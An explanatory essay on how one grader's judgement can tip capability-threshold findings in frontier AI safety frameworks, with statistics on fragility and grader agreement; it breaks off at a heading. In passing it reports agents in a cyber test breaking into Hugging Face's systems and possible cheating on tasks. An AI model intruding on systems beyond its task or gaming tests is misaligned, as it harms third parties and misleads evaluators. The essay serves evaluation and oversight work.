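# How a grader's judgement on one rubric item can change a threshold decision in frontier AI capability evaluations

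## How judged items feed decisions about dangerous capabilities

A frontier AI safety framework is a public document in which a company that builds highly capable AI models commits to stronger safeguards once a model reaches a stated level of dangerous capability, called a capability threshold. The frameworks address severe harms such as AI help with biological weapons, AI-driven attacks on critical computer systems, or automated AI research that outpaces society's ability to manage it. Twelve developers had published a framework by the time METR, a research organisation that tests models for dangerous abilities, released its comparison, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Capability thresholds are one of those common elements.

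To find out whether a model has reached a threshold, companies run capability evaluations. They set the model tasks, bring in experts to probe it, run experiments with human participants, or ask their own staff how much the model can do. Someone has to judge much of this evidence. One biologist may call an error in a model's laboratory plan fatal, while another thinks any technician would fix it. It can be unclear whether a model solved a programming task cleverly or cheated. A single judgement usually has little effect on the average, but it matters when the evidence is close to the threshold or when there is so little evidence that one answer substantially affects the result.

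### From a task to a formal determination

An evaluation begins with the model's output, such as a piece of code, a written protocol or a long record of actions on a computer. Evaluators divide the output into rubric items, each judged separately. An item can be one criterion in a marking scheme, one attempt at a task or one answer in a survey. A grader then codes each item, which means assigning it to a category such as pass, fail, cheating or critical error. The grader may be a person or a language model, called an autograder.

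An aggregation rule, such as an average or a count, combines the coded items into one result. Under a veto, another such rule, a single critical error fails the whole answer regardless of the other items. Evaluators compare the result with a cutoff, if there is one, and the distance between the two is the decision margin. People with authority in the company then weigh the result with everything else they know and make a formal determination, which is the company's official finding on whether the model has reached the threshold.

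OpenAI went through these steps in the summer of 2026 with Astra, which it released in September as GPT-6 Astra. The threshold was the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model can reach this level in either of two ways. It can find and build working zero-day exploits (attacks on flaws that the software's makers do not yet know about) of every severity, across many well-defended critical systems, without human intervention. Or it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

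Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a set of tasks in which a model must turn known flaws into working attacks. The evaluators worried that Astra might have seen the answers in its training data, a problem called contamination, so they built a second test from 20 serious and more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra got its own code to run far more often on this test than the company's earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI gave no pass mark.

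Experts then tested Astra on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and it found previously unknown flaws in both. In the browser, it chained the flaws into an attack that escaped the sandbox and ran commands on the host machine. In the operating system, it went from an ordinary user account to full control. On September 1 OpenAI announced that Astra met the Critical threshold, and attributed this finding to the investigation as a whole. No stated rule connects the benchmark scores and the expert findings to that conclusion, so an outsider cannot tell which piece of evidence, if any, would have changed it by being absent.

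### The frameworks of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* distinguishes two levels of capability. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a model at the "High" level could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a model at the "Critical" level could open unprecedented routes. OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards in place before it deploys a High model. For a Critical model, it also needs them during development, whether or not it plans a release.

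The two conditions for Critical cyber capability contain no numbers, so someone has to decide how many systems count as "many", which defences make a target "hardened", and how much human help is compatible with "without human intervention". An internal body of safety leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, makes recommendations, OpenAI's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the process. It is now less clear who does the preparatory work. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, which OpenAI disputes. OpenAI has a separate document for legal compliance, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, but still uses the Preparedness Framework to define its own approach. In August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI promised to revise that approach.

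OpenAI took much of its action on Astra before the formal determination. On August 7 it announced that it could not rule out Critical capability. It tightened security, paused internal work on Astra that fell short of the new controls, and extended monitoring to all of the model's uses as an agent. OpenAI estimated that its monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. Some training was also paused for two weeks that summer, but this followed a separate incident rather than the threshold decision. Agents taking a cyber test had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. By September 3, when OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra was on general release with additional safeguards. A Critical finding thus changes how a company builds and releases a model, but need not keep it off the market.

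Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1 of April 17, calls its main thresholds Critical Capability Levels. A model reaches the cyber level if it helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm "at severe scale". It reaches one of the AI research levels if it has sped up AI development so much that progress is substantially faster than historical rates, and another if it could fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at roughly comparable cost. Version 3.1 also added Tracked Capability Levels, which are lower thresholds for significant but less than severe risks. None of these definitions includes a numerical score.

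Numerical results may be used one step earlier, in the "alert threshold" that the company defines for each critical level. This threshold can draw on test results, expert assessments and other information, and a model should reach it before reaching the critical level itself. When a model does, staff assess how close it is to the critical level, with internal and external experts "as needed", and draw up a response plan, which usually consists of mitigations. However, a result that crosses the alert threshold can also lead the company to update the threshold, if staff conclude that the risk remains acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level. There can be good reason for this, since an alert that comes too early is of little use.

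Under the framework, a model that reaches no threshold is acceptable to deploy. If a model reaches a critical level, Google DeepMind must write a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, and "the appropriate governance function" must accept it before any external release. Google DeepMind does not say who makes up that function, and concedes that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis". The newsletter frontierrisk, in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomed the new lower levels but called the governance section thin. It found that the framework still depends on internal judgement, with little accountability to outsiders.

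Anthropic's framework has changed the most. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the first version, from September 2023, tied capability levels to sets of safeguards called AI Safety Levels and committed the company to pause if it could not implement the next set in time. The company rewrote the policy in February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now in version 3.4 of July 8, makes Risk Reports central. In these reports the company describes the risk from its models, and the policy sets rules for their timing, contents, publication and external review. The AI Safety Levels remain in an appendix of notes. Since version 3.1, the policy has also stated that Anthropic may pause development even when the policy does not require it.

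Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research comes closest to being numerical. The February wording described AI compressing two years of progress into one, which could mean doubling either researchers' productivity or the pace at which AI capabilities improve. In April, Anthropic clarified that it meant the pace of improvement. The company has since revised this threshold again, along with its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons, according to its August *Risk Report* (2026).

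Anthropic makes the finding itself. In April 2026 its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, gained the power to request an external review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers. The Trust had not requested a review by the time of the August report, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

Thresholds stated in words have some advantages. A numerical pass mark gives a company a reason to train towards it or argue about the last point, and a test that looked demanding when someone wrote the policy may be trivial a year later. A verbal threshold lets decision-makers discount a score they have reason to distrust, as OpenAI did with ExploitBench. But it also shifts discretion from a grader who codes an item under a written rubric to a few senior people who weigh everything at once. Outsiders can follow their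 reasoning only as far as the company publishes it.

### Why saturated tests lead to expert judgement and staff surveys

Capability tests are better at showing that a model lacks a dangerous capability than at showing that it has one. A model that cannot exploit a known flaw is very unlikely to break into hardened systems unaided, so a low score can rule out that danger without much testing. A high score is weaker evidence, because the test is usually easier and tidier than the task that the threshold describes. Once models pass nearly every item, the test is saturated and can no longer distinguish a model slightly above the level it can measure from one far above it.

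In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automated AI research, but acknowledged that ruling out a crossing had become harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Most of the relevant tests of autonomous work had saturated, so the company relied primarily on a survey of 16 of its own staff, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. By August, the clearest of its evaluations no longer showed gains in capability, as The Next Web reported. Anthropic pointed instead to the pace of its own research, judging that AI had increased it significantly but not yet doubled it.

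Under its framework, Google DeepMind may similarly use information about how much its own research has accelerated to assess its thresholds for AI research. Outside attackers might put more effort than the company's testers into drawing a dangerous cyber capability out of a model, but Google DeepMind does not expect anyone to put significantly more effort into AI research than it does.

Evidence of this sort is closer to what the thresholds describe, and some of it is very solid. A working attack on a hardened browser comes from an expert-led assessment but leaves little to opinion, because the commands either ran on the host machine or did not. A colleague's estimate of whether a model could do a junior researcher's job is almost entirely opinion. Such estimates are also few. In a survey of 16 people, each answer makes up about 6% of the result, and the respondents work for the company whose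 obligations depend on their answers. Anthropic partly avoided this problem in February by publishing a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, even though it had found that the model did not cross the threshold. It had earlier promised such a report for every frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. When a company takes a precaution whether or not a threshold is crossed, less depends on how it codes the doubtful answers.

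### Where discretion enters

Discretion here means that two competent people could treat the same evidence differently and both defend what they did. It can enter at several points between the model's output and the formal determination.

- Someone defines what counts as an item. While taking the V8 test, Astra discovered two zero-day flaws and used them as part of an attack. If the item is "exploit the flaw supplied", a grader might fail a run that got in by another route. If the item is "get code to run in the browser engine", the same run passes, and is the more alarming for it.
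- A grader codes the item. The written categories rarely fit every case, and the grader has to decide whether a wrong temperature in a protocol is a critical error or a blemish.
- Evaluators exclude items, because the test environment broke, the model may have seen the answer, or the run looks like cheating. Every exclusion also changes the denominator.
- Evaluators go back to a respondent whose answer is unclear or surprising. A second conversation can clear up a real misunderstanding. It can also tilt the result, if the only people who get a second call are those whose answers would have put the model over the threshold.
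- Decision-makers weigh the whole, choosing how far a perfect benchmark score, an expert's doubts and a staff survey should each count. Under Google DeepMind's framework they may also adjust the alert threshold.

Plain error is a different matter, because nobody would defend it once it was discovered. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February report and found that the company's summary of its staff survey had counted one missing response as a negative one. Anthropic could defensibly have left the response out or asked the employee again, but recording a "no" that nobody gave was a mistake that needed correcting.

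Sampling noise is a separate source of variation. If Anthropic had drawn another 16 employees, or OpenAI had run Astra through the same tasks a second time, the results would probably have changed a little even under the same grading standards. Statisticians can estimate the size of this variation, and the GPT-6 Astra system card gives 95% confidence intervals for some of its scores for that purpose. These intervals do not cover the grader's discretion. More runs narrow the interval but do not settle a dispute over whether a certain kind of run counts as cheating, because the dispute applies to the new runs too. A precise-looking score can therefore depend heavily on how someone chose to classify a group of cases.

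### What a recoded item can change

The smallest effect recoding can have is to change a score. In late September, OpenAI revised Astra's published results on HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions, after finding that it had misconfigured the earlier run. The revision corrected an error and did not involve a grader's discretion, but it similarly changed a published figure without giving any reason to change the finding about cyber capability.

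Recoding may also change what a reader can reasonably conclude from the evidence, even if the score stays the same. Astra's score on ExploitBench remained 100% after the evaluators began to suspect contamination, but it became weaker evidence that the model could attack software it had never seen.

A change in the formal determination is much rarer and much harder to demonstrate. Between August 7 and September 1, OpenAI's position on Astra went from "cannot rule out" to a finding that the model met the threshold. The company attributed the change to further evaluations and expert work taken together, and did not single out any item. To show that recoding one item alone would have moved the result across the threshold, an outsider would need the item-level results, the rule for combining them and the threshold itself. Companies publish item-level results only in part. Where the threshold is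 a verbal description and the rule is a group's overall judgement, nobody can recompute the determination. Outside reanalysis can then show that a score, and sometimes a conclusion, was fragile, but not whether the decision-makers would have decided differently.

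## When one item is enough to change the result

How much one judgement can matter depends on the aggregation rule and on how far the result is from the cutoff. Voting theorists, medical statisticians and examination boards have each developed part of the mathematics, which applies to any capability evaluation that produces a score.

### Pivotal items and the decision margin

A weighted rubric score is S = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ, where wᵢ is the weight of item i and xᵢ is 1 if the item is coded as a pass and 0 if it is coded as a fail. The model reaches the threshold c if S ≥ c. An item is pivotal if recoding it alone would change whether the model reaches the threshold. Recoding a fail as a pass raises S by the item's weight, so a failed item is pivotal if S < c but S + wᵢ ≥ c. A passed item is pivotal if S ≥ c but S − wᵢ < c.

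If graders give a model's laboratory plan 64 points out of 100 and the threshold is 70, the decision margin is 6 points. A failed item worth 10 points is pivotal, because recoding it as passed would be enough to change the result. If the failed items are worth 5 points each, it would take two. An evaluator can find the smallest number of recodings that changes the result by adding up the weights of the failed items, heaviest first, until the total covers the margin. If all items weigh the same, that number is the margin divided by the weight of one item, rounded up.

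This arithmetic treats every failed item as open to recoding, but a grader who has watched a program crash cannot defensibly record that it ran. A result's security depends on the smallest number of defensible recodings that would change it, and therefore on how many items are in real dispute as well as on the margin. A result five items from the threshold may be less secure than one that is a single item away, if graders could reasonably argue about ten items in the first case and none in the second.

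The idea of a pivotal item comes from the study of elections. O'Donnell (2014), in *Social choice, computational complexity, Gaussian geometry, and Boolean functions*, traces it to the geneticist Penrose and the lawyer Banzhaf, and defines a voter's influence as the probability that their ballot decides the outcome. Under majority rule, a ballot is decisive only when the others split evenly. If everyone votes by tossing a coin, this happens about 18% of the time with 21 voters and 8% of the time with 101. The probability falls with the square root of the number of voters, so a ballot is only about ten times less likely to be decisive when there are a hundred times as many voters.

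One item is much less likely to decide the result when a model's expected score is far from the threshold. Suppose a model must pass a majority of 21 items and passes each with probability 80% instead of 50%. The chance that the first 20 items split evenly, leaving the last one to decide the result, is then about 0.2%.

O'Donnell also considers voting machines that misrecord each ballot with a small probability δ. In a large coin-toss election, the chance that these errors change the winner approaches arccos(1 − 2δ)/π, which is about 6% when 1% of ballots are misrecorded and about 14% when 5% are. Adding voters does not lower these figures, because the typical winning margin and the typical net error both grow with the square root of the number of voters. Likewise, adding items to an evaluation will not settle the classification of a model whose true ability lies exactly at the threshold.

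### The fragility index in clinical trials

Medical researchers have the most practice in counting how many outcomes would have to be recoded to change a result. By convention, they call a trial result statistically significant if its p-value is below 0.05, meaning a difference at least that large would arise less than 5% of the time if the treatment did nothing. Walsh, Srinathan and colleagues (2014), in *The statistical significance of randomized controlled trial results is frequently fragile*, proposed a fragility index to go with the p-value. It is the smallest number of patients whose outcome would have to change from "no event" to "event" (a heart attack, say) for the result to stop being significant.

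They illustrate it with two imaginary trials. In one, 1 of 100 patients on a drug has a heart attack, compared with 9 of 100 on a placebo. In the other, 200 of 4,000 patients on the drug have heart attacks, compared with 250 of 4,000 on the placebo. Both trials have a p-value of 0.02. One more heart attack in the drug group raises the small trial's p-value to 0.06, so its fragility index is 1. The same change makes no meaningful difference to the large trial.

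Among 399 significant results from leading medical journals, the median index was 8, and a quarter of the trials had an index of 3 or less. In 53% of the trials that clearly reported how many patients they had lost track of, that number was larger than the index. The missing patients could have overturned the result if enough of those in the group that did better had fared badly. Runs that evaluators exclude from a capability test pose the same problem. If evaluators exclude more runs than they would need to recode to change the result, the decision to exclude them may matter more than the grading of the rest.

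Forty of the 399 trials had an index of 0, meaning they lost significance when Walsh and colleagues applied their standard test instead of the trial's own, even though no patient's outcome changed. *Application of the Reverse Fragility Index* covers 167 trials that missed significance, and the median number of changed outcomes needed to reach it was also 8. For dangerous capabilities, a fragile result just below the threshold is more worrying than one just above it, because it may spare a company its obligations.

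The blog post *Fragility index is too fragile* (2017) calls the index a clever idea "built on a foundation of sand", because it still depends on the significance threshold that many statisticians want to abandon. The index may also add little to the p-value. *The Fragility Index of Randomized Controlled Trials for Preterm Neonates* found a correlation of −0.857 between the two in 66 trials on premature babies. The criticism of the threshold applies only partly to capability evaluations. Nothing in nature changes at a p-value of 0.05, but a company that crosses its own capability cutoff takes on real obligations, so the distance to the cutoff matters even if the company chose it arbitrarily.

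A more useful criticism for graders is that the index may depend on changing the outcomes of very unusual cases. Alexander, Baer and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility measures for typical cases*, simulated a trial of 800 people in which 20 of the 400 treated patients and 15 of the 400 controls had an event. Changing seven outcomes would make the difference significant, but all seven would have to come from the 15 controls with an event, who make up 1.9% of the participants.

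Alexander and colleagues therefore ask how large a group must be for more than half of all groups of that size to contain enough people to reverse the result. In data on 1,629 smokers, the ordinary index was 6 and this version was 21. They also describe a variant that allows only sufficiently likely changes of outcome. The equivalent in grading is to recode only items on which a second competent grader might well disagree.

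### Counts, vetoes and ratios

The effect of a disagreement between graders depends on how item scores are aggregated. In the simplest case, the result is a count of passes. Suppose a model passes 11 of 20 tasks and the threshold is 12. Changing any one disputed fail to a pass would then change the result. If five fails are disputed, and a second grader would independently pass each with probability 0.2, the chance that at least one becomes a pass is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. The second grader would therefore probably reach the opposite result, despite agreeing with the first on an average of four of the five disputed items.

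The 67% depends on assumptions that may not hold, including that none of the 11 passes is disputed. If three of them are disputed too, and the second grader would fail each with probability 0.2, some changes offset each other and the chance of reaching 12 falls to about 45%.

The other assumption is that the disputed items are independent. Five disputed fails may all depend on the same question, such as whether a model may use a file that the evaluators left in the test environment by mistake. The second grader then passes all five or none, which makes a change of result less likely if the threshold is 12 or 13 and more likely if it is 14.

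| Line (the model has 11 passes) | Fails that must become passes | Chance of reaching the line, five separate disputes | Chance of reaching the line, one shared dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1 | 67% | 20% |
| 13 | 2 | 26% | 20% |
| 14 | 3 | 6% | 20% |

A margin of three items therefore protects fairly well against scattered disagreements but much less well against a disagreement of principle, so it helps to ask what the disputed items have in common before counting them.

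A single item has far more influence when it can veto the whole result. Suppose that a model writes a protocol with ten sound steps, and that the protocol fails if the grader finds one critical failure, meaning an error serious enough to make the whole plan unworkable. If the grader independently has a 5% chance of wrongly calling each step a critical failure, the protocol passes with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. The grader therefore rejects about four in ten sound protocols, despite judging 95% of the steps correctly. With 20 steps, the grader rejects nearly two thirds of them. For any given step in the ten-step protocol, there is a 63% chance that the other nine pass, which leaves the result to the grader's judgement on that step.

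These errors make a capable model look less capable, which is the unsafe direction to err in a test of dangerous abilities. Still, an average would exaggerate what the model can do, because it would give nine tenths of the marks to a protocol that produces nothing due to one fatal step. The veto fits the task better, but it needs much more accurate grading of each step.

When a threshold is set on a ratio, a small change in the denominator can matter more than the same change in the numerator. An uplift trial, for example, compares how well people do a task with and without an AI model. Suppose the threshold is a threefold improvement, and 58% of participants succeed with the model and 20% without it. The ratio is 0.58/0.20, or 2.9. Raising the numerator by one percentage point gives 2.95, which is still below the threshold, but lowering the denominator by one point gives 3.05, which is above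 it. If the group without the model has only 20 people, four of whom succeed, a grader who fails one of those four lowers the group's success rate to 15% and raises the ratio to nearly 3.9.

Lenient grading can also lower a result when the result is a ratio. If two groups score 58% and 20%, the ratio is 2.9. A lenient grader who adds five points to both groups raises the scores to 63% and 25%, which lowers the ratio to about 2.5. A strict grader who takes five points from both raises it to about 3.5. The difference between the groups is 38 points in all three cases, so a threshold on the difference would not be affected by leniency that adds the same number of points to both groups.

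### Why a lenient grader does more harm than a careless one

Suppose two graders each misjudge 10% of the items on a 100-item test. The careless grader's mistakes are equally likely to raise or lower the score, so most of them cancel and the typical net error is about three points. The lenient grader's mistakes all raise the score, adding ten points. With 400 items and the same error rate, the careless grader's typical error shrinks from about 3% of the total to 1.6%. The lenient grader's error stays at 10%, even though the larger test makes the score look more precise.

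Classical test theory, the traditional statistical model of examinations, treats an observed score as a true score plus random error that averages out to zero. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *What Does Your Benchmark Really Measure?*, argue that for AI tests the model needs further terms for influences that push scores consistently in one direction. They compared the original wording of test questions with many natural rewordings and found a systematic bias in 38 of 56 experiments, the largest being 15 percentage points. This bias came from the wording of the questions, not the grading, but a lenient grader also pushes scores consistently in one direction.

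Even random grading errors cancel only in part, and they tend to pull scores towards 50%. If a model truly passes 80 of 100 items, a grader who miscodes a random tenth of them will turn about eight passes into fails and about two fails into passes. The score falls to about 74 because there were more passes than fails to miscode.

Evaluators can correct for both problems if they know the grader's error rates. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, derive the correction for an autograder. Their aim is to certify that a model's failure rate is below a tolerated level α, but the same algebra works for the share of dangerous tasks that a model completes. If the autograder credits a real success with probability TPR (the true positive rate) and a real failure with probability FPR (the false positive rate), a model whose true success rate is exactly α will on average score

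α′ = FPR + (TPR − FPR) · α.

Evaluators should compare the observed score with the corrected threshold α′, not the original threshold α. If α is 25% and a grader credits 90% of real successes and 10% of real failures, α′ is 30%. A lenient grader who credits 98% and 20% raises α′ to almost 40%, and a strict one who credits 70% and 2% lowers it to 19%. An observed score of 30% then corresponds to a true success rate of about 13% under the lenient grader and 41% under the strict one. These gaps are much larger than any that a single pivotal item could produce. Agreement statistics are needed to measure how much real graders differ.

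### Cut scores in examinations

A finding that a model has or has not reached a threshold is a category, like an exam grade. Examination boards, which grade very large numbers of candidates, measure how often a grade would come out differently. Classification consistency is the probability that two equivalent versions of a test put the same person in the same category, and classification accuracy is the probability that the category matches the person's true score. Livingston and Lewis (1993), in *Estimating the Consistency and Accuracy of Classifications Based on Composite Scores*, showed how to estimate both from a single sitting, for any kind of score, including weighted composites. Young and Yoon (1998), in *Estimating the Consistency and Accuracy of Classifications in a Standards-Referenced Assessment*, regard these probabilities as the natural measure of quality for a test that reports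 its results as categories.

England's exams regulator, Ofqual, has applied this approach to the marking itself. Exam boards check examiners by mixing in answers that senior examiners have already marked, and they treat the senior mark as "definitive". In *Marking consistency metrics*, Rhead, Black and Pinot de Moira used 16.4 million marking records, nearly all from such checks in 2017, to estimate the probability that a candidate receives the grade the definitive marks would give. It ranged from 0.96 for one mathematics qualification to 0.52 for one in English language and literature. In every qualification, however, the probability of receiving either the definitive grade or an adjacent one was above 0.95.

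The risk is highest near the grade boundaries. Suppose that marking errors have no overall bias and a standard deviation of two marks. A candidate whose definitive mark is exactly at the boundary has about a 50% chance of landing on the correct side. The chance rises to 84% for a candidate two marks above the boundary and 98% for one four marks above it. Rhead and colleagues also found that whole qualifications are more reliable than their component papers, because errors partly cancel when the marks are added and because the boundaries are further apart.

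These figures should be applied to AI with caution, for two reasons. First, they are averages over large groups of candidates, most of them some way from a boundary, whereas a company classifies one model at a time and needs to know the probability at that model's score. Second, the measure treats the senior examiner's mark as correct. Rhead and colleagues point out that some answers may have more than one legitimate mark, so the probability of receiving a legitimate grade would be somewhat higher. A capability evaluation may have no senior examiner whose code everyone accepts.

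### Conclusions that depend on a few data points

Economists have found the same sensitivity in far larger datasets. In *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020) asked how few observations they would have to remove to reverse a published study's conclusion. In a study of small loans in Mexico, removing one household out of about 16,500 changed the estimated effect on profits from negative to positive. In a study of Medicaid, the American health insurance programme for people on low incomes, removing less than 1% of the data could change the sign of some estimated health effects.

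There are more than a billion ways to choose four observations out of 400, so checking them all at one second each would take over 33 years. Broderick and colleagues instead estimate how much the result would change if a given observation counted for slightly less. They rank the observations by this influence, remove the most influential ones and rerun the analysis to confirm the effect.

They attribute the sensitivity to a signal that is weak relative to the noise in the data. It can occur without extreme outliers or a mistaken model, and it can persist in very large samples. Ordinary standard errors do not measure it, so a result with a narrow confidence interval may still be sensitive in this way. Some results in the same set of studies held after 5% or even 10% of the data was removed.

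*Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to rankings of language models. On Chatbot Arena, users compare two models' answers to the same prompt and vote for the better one, and a statistical model turns the votes into a score for each language model. Removing 2 of the 57,477 votes changed which model came first. In both votes, one leading model had lost to a much weaker one, ranked 43rd or 45th. The models that swapped places were two preview versions of GPT-4, so the change in ranking showed very little about what either could do.

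On MT-bench, a set of 80 carefully designed questions, Huang and colleagues had to remove 92 of 3,355 human votes (2.7%) to change which model ranked first. They suggest that expert annotators and better questions may explain the difference. Replacing human judges with language models did not make the rankings consistently more or less robust.

This kind of search finds the worst case. Dropping two random votes from Chatbot Arena would almost certainly change nothing, and nobody has shown that the two influential votes were wrong. Dropping an item also differs from recoding it. In the example with 11 passes out of 20, the threshold is 12, or 60%. Recoding one fail as a pass reaches it, but excluding one fail gives only 11 out of 19, or 58%, and evaluators would have to exclude two to get past 60%. Because recoding can change a score more than excluding the same number of items, a check that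 only drops data may miss a pivotal item.

### Is sensitivity near the line a defect?

Some cases will fall close to any threshold. Rhead and colleagues cite a long-standing argument from research on examinations that, unless a test is perfectly reliable, some of the people who score just inside a grade have true scores outside it. Moving the boundary only changes which people this affects. On this view, finding a pivotal item shows that a model was near the threshold and doesn't reveal a fault in the evaluation. A wrong result may also do little harm, because a model that can do 11 of 20 dangerous tasks is hardly safer than one that can do 12.

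The argument holds for a model whose true ability is close to the threshold, but a score can be close to the threshold when the ability is not. If five disputed fails depend on the same question, a model with 11 passes may deserve 16, which is a considerable difference. A veto is a clearer exception, because a protocol with ten sound steps fails outright if the grader wrongly rejects one of them, even though the protocol was not borderline. Sensitivity to one item is harmless when only the last point is in doubt, but much less so when it is a sign of wider doubt about the score.

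English examination boards distribute most on-screen marking question by question, so an examiner usually does not see how close a candidate is to a grade boundary. By contrast, a small team that grades all of a model's runs can easily know which item will decide the result, and may work for the company that would bear the consequences. An item's influence on the result is therefore a reason to keep its grader from knowing about that influence.

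How sensitive a result is to individual grades should affect how strongly evaluators state their conclusion. When a result depends on a few observations, Broderick and colleagues advise researchers to interpret it more narrowly rather than discard it. An evaluator could similarly report that the model fell one task short of the threshold, with five fails in dispute, rather than only that it fell short.

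### The costs of a missed danger and a false alarm

If some misclassification near the threshold is unavoidable, the choice of threshold determines which mistake is more common. The evaluation can place a model below the threshold when it has the capability (a missed danger) or above it when it doesn't (a false alarm).

A company can decide whether to act by comparing the expected harm from each mistake. Let p be the probability that the model has the capability, M the harm from missing it and F the harm from a false alarm. Acting is better when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, or when p is greater than F/(F + M). If the two mistakes are equally harmful, the company should act once the capability is more likely than not. If missing the capability is nine times as harmful as a false alarm, the threshold falls to 10%, and if it is 99 times as harmful, to 1%. OpenAI's decision to tighten security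 when it could not yet rule out Critical capability in Astra fits this reasoning, since the company did not wait for the evidence to favour a positive finding.

Feng and colleagues build the asymmetry into their test. The evaluator first fixes the acceptable risk of certifying an unsafe model, say 5%, and then tries to minimise the risk of withholding a safe one. To stay within the 5%, their procedure lowers the corrected line further, to allow for uncertainty about the autograder's error rates. The earlier grader credits 90% of real successes and 10% of real failures. If evaluators estimated those rates from 100 items that people had also labelled, 25 of them real successes, the highest score at which they may certify the model falls from 30% to about 25%, even with 10,000 autograded items.

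Because of this caution, a model with a true success rate of 19%, well under the 25% line, would have only an even chance of being certified. Nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the 100 human labels, so labelling a few hundred more items by hand would reduce it far more than grading another 10,000 automatically.

False alarms also make up a larger share of flags when dangerous models are rare. Suppose that 5 models in 100 have the capability, and that a cautious line catches 95% of them but also flags 20% of the others. About 24 models will be flagged, and 19 of those flags will be false. That may be acceptable if a flag leads to another week of testing, but hard to sustain if it halts a release. Where to set the line therefore depends on what happens when a model crosses it. A company that attaches a modest first response, as Google DeepMind does with its alert thresholds, can set the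 line lower. Decision rules for borderline results, such as requiring a second test within a stated margin, serve the same purpose.

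## How much graders disagree

The more graders disagree in practice, the more likely a second grader is to code a pivotal item differently. Researchers measure this disagreement by having several experts, or several language models, grade the same answers independently. In studies from 2025 and 2026, agreement ranges from nearly complete to worse than chance, partly because the studies use different statistics.

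### Measures of agreement

The simplest measure is percent agreement, the share of items to which two graders give the same code. Suppose two graders code 100 attempts at a dangerous task. They both pass 2 attempts and both fail 92. They disagree on the other 6, with each grader passing 3 that the other fails. Their agreement is 94%, but that is only 3.5 percentage points more than chance would produce. Each grader fails 95 of the 100 attempts, and two graders who each failed 95% of attempts at random would agree 90.5% of the time (0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05).

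Cohen's kappa measures how far two graders exceed this chance agreement. If pₒ is the agreement they achieve and pₑ is the agreement they would reach by chance, then

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ).

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at chance level and negative for anything worse. In the example it is 0.035/0.095, or 0.37. It is this low because the graders agreed on only 2 of the 8 attempts that at least one of them passed. If successes had been as common as failures, with both graders passing the same 47 attempts, both failing another 47 and each alone passing 3 of the other 6, percent agreement would still be 94% but kappa would be 0.88. In tests for dangerous capabilities, successes are often rare and matter most, so a high percent agreement may consist almost entirely of agreement about obvious failures.

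Fleiss's kappa measures agreement beyond chance among three or more graders. Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to that expected by chance. It can be used when some ratings are missing, and on ordered or numerical scales it can count small differences between ratings as less disagreement than large ones. The intraclass correlation (ICC) is for numerical scores, and estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from real differences between the answers rather than from the graders. A common version, ICC(2,1), gives the reliability of a single grader, and ICC(2,k) gives the reliability of the average of k graders.

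Gwet's coefficients use the same formula as kappa but estimate chance agreement differently. The estimate is based on the assumption that graders guess only on items that are hard to code, and that most agreement on easy failures is therefore genuine. For pass/fail codes, the estimate is 2π(1 − π), where π is the average pass rate. In the example, this gives a chance agreement of 9.5%, compared with 90.5% for kappa, and a coefficient of 0.93.

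| Statistic | Data it suits | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | Any categories, as a first description | 94% |
| Cohen's kappa | Two graders, unordered categories | 0.37 |
| Fleiss's kappa | Three or more graders, unordered categories | 0.37 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Any number of graders, gaps in the data, any type of scale | 0.37 |
| Gwet's AC1 (AC2 for ordered categories) | Categories of which one is much more common than the rest | 0.93 |
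| Intraclass correlation | Numerical scores | Not meant for pass/fail codes |

An evaluator could therefore report 94%, 0.93 or 0.37 for the same codes without making any error. It is safest to publish the four counts so that readers can calculate whichever figure they prefer. The usual verbal labels and cutoffs are less helpful because they do not depend on what happens if the graders are wrong. On the widely used Landis and Koch scale, a kappa of 0.21 to 0.40 is "fair", up to 0.60 "moderate", up to 0.80 "substantial" and above that "almost perfect". By similar conventions, an ICC below 0.40 is poor and an alpha below 0.67 is too low to support conclusions.

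Published results include cases much like the example. In *WHBench* (2026), a test of answers about women's health, two language models gave the same code for equity 91.7% of the time, but kappa was only 0.153. In *A Validated Prompt Bank for Malicious Code Generation* (Young and Moody, 2026), five language models sorted 3,133 prompts into requests for working code and requests for knowledge. Fleiss's kappa was 0.876 overall, but −0.001 for one source of prompts, because the models labelled nearly every prompt there as a request for code, leaving almost no variation to measure. For another source, where all five models labelled all 320 prompts as code, Young and Moody report a kappa of 1.000, though the formula gives zero divided by zero, which is undefined. The most informative kappa is 0.775, for the source with the most borderline prompts.

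### Agreement on the decision

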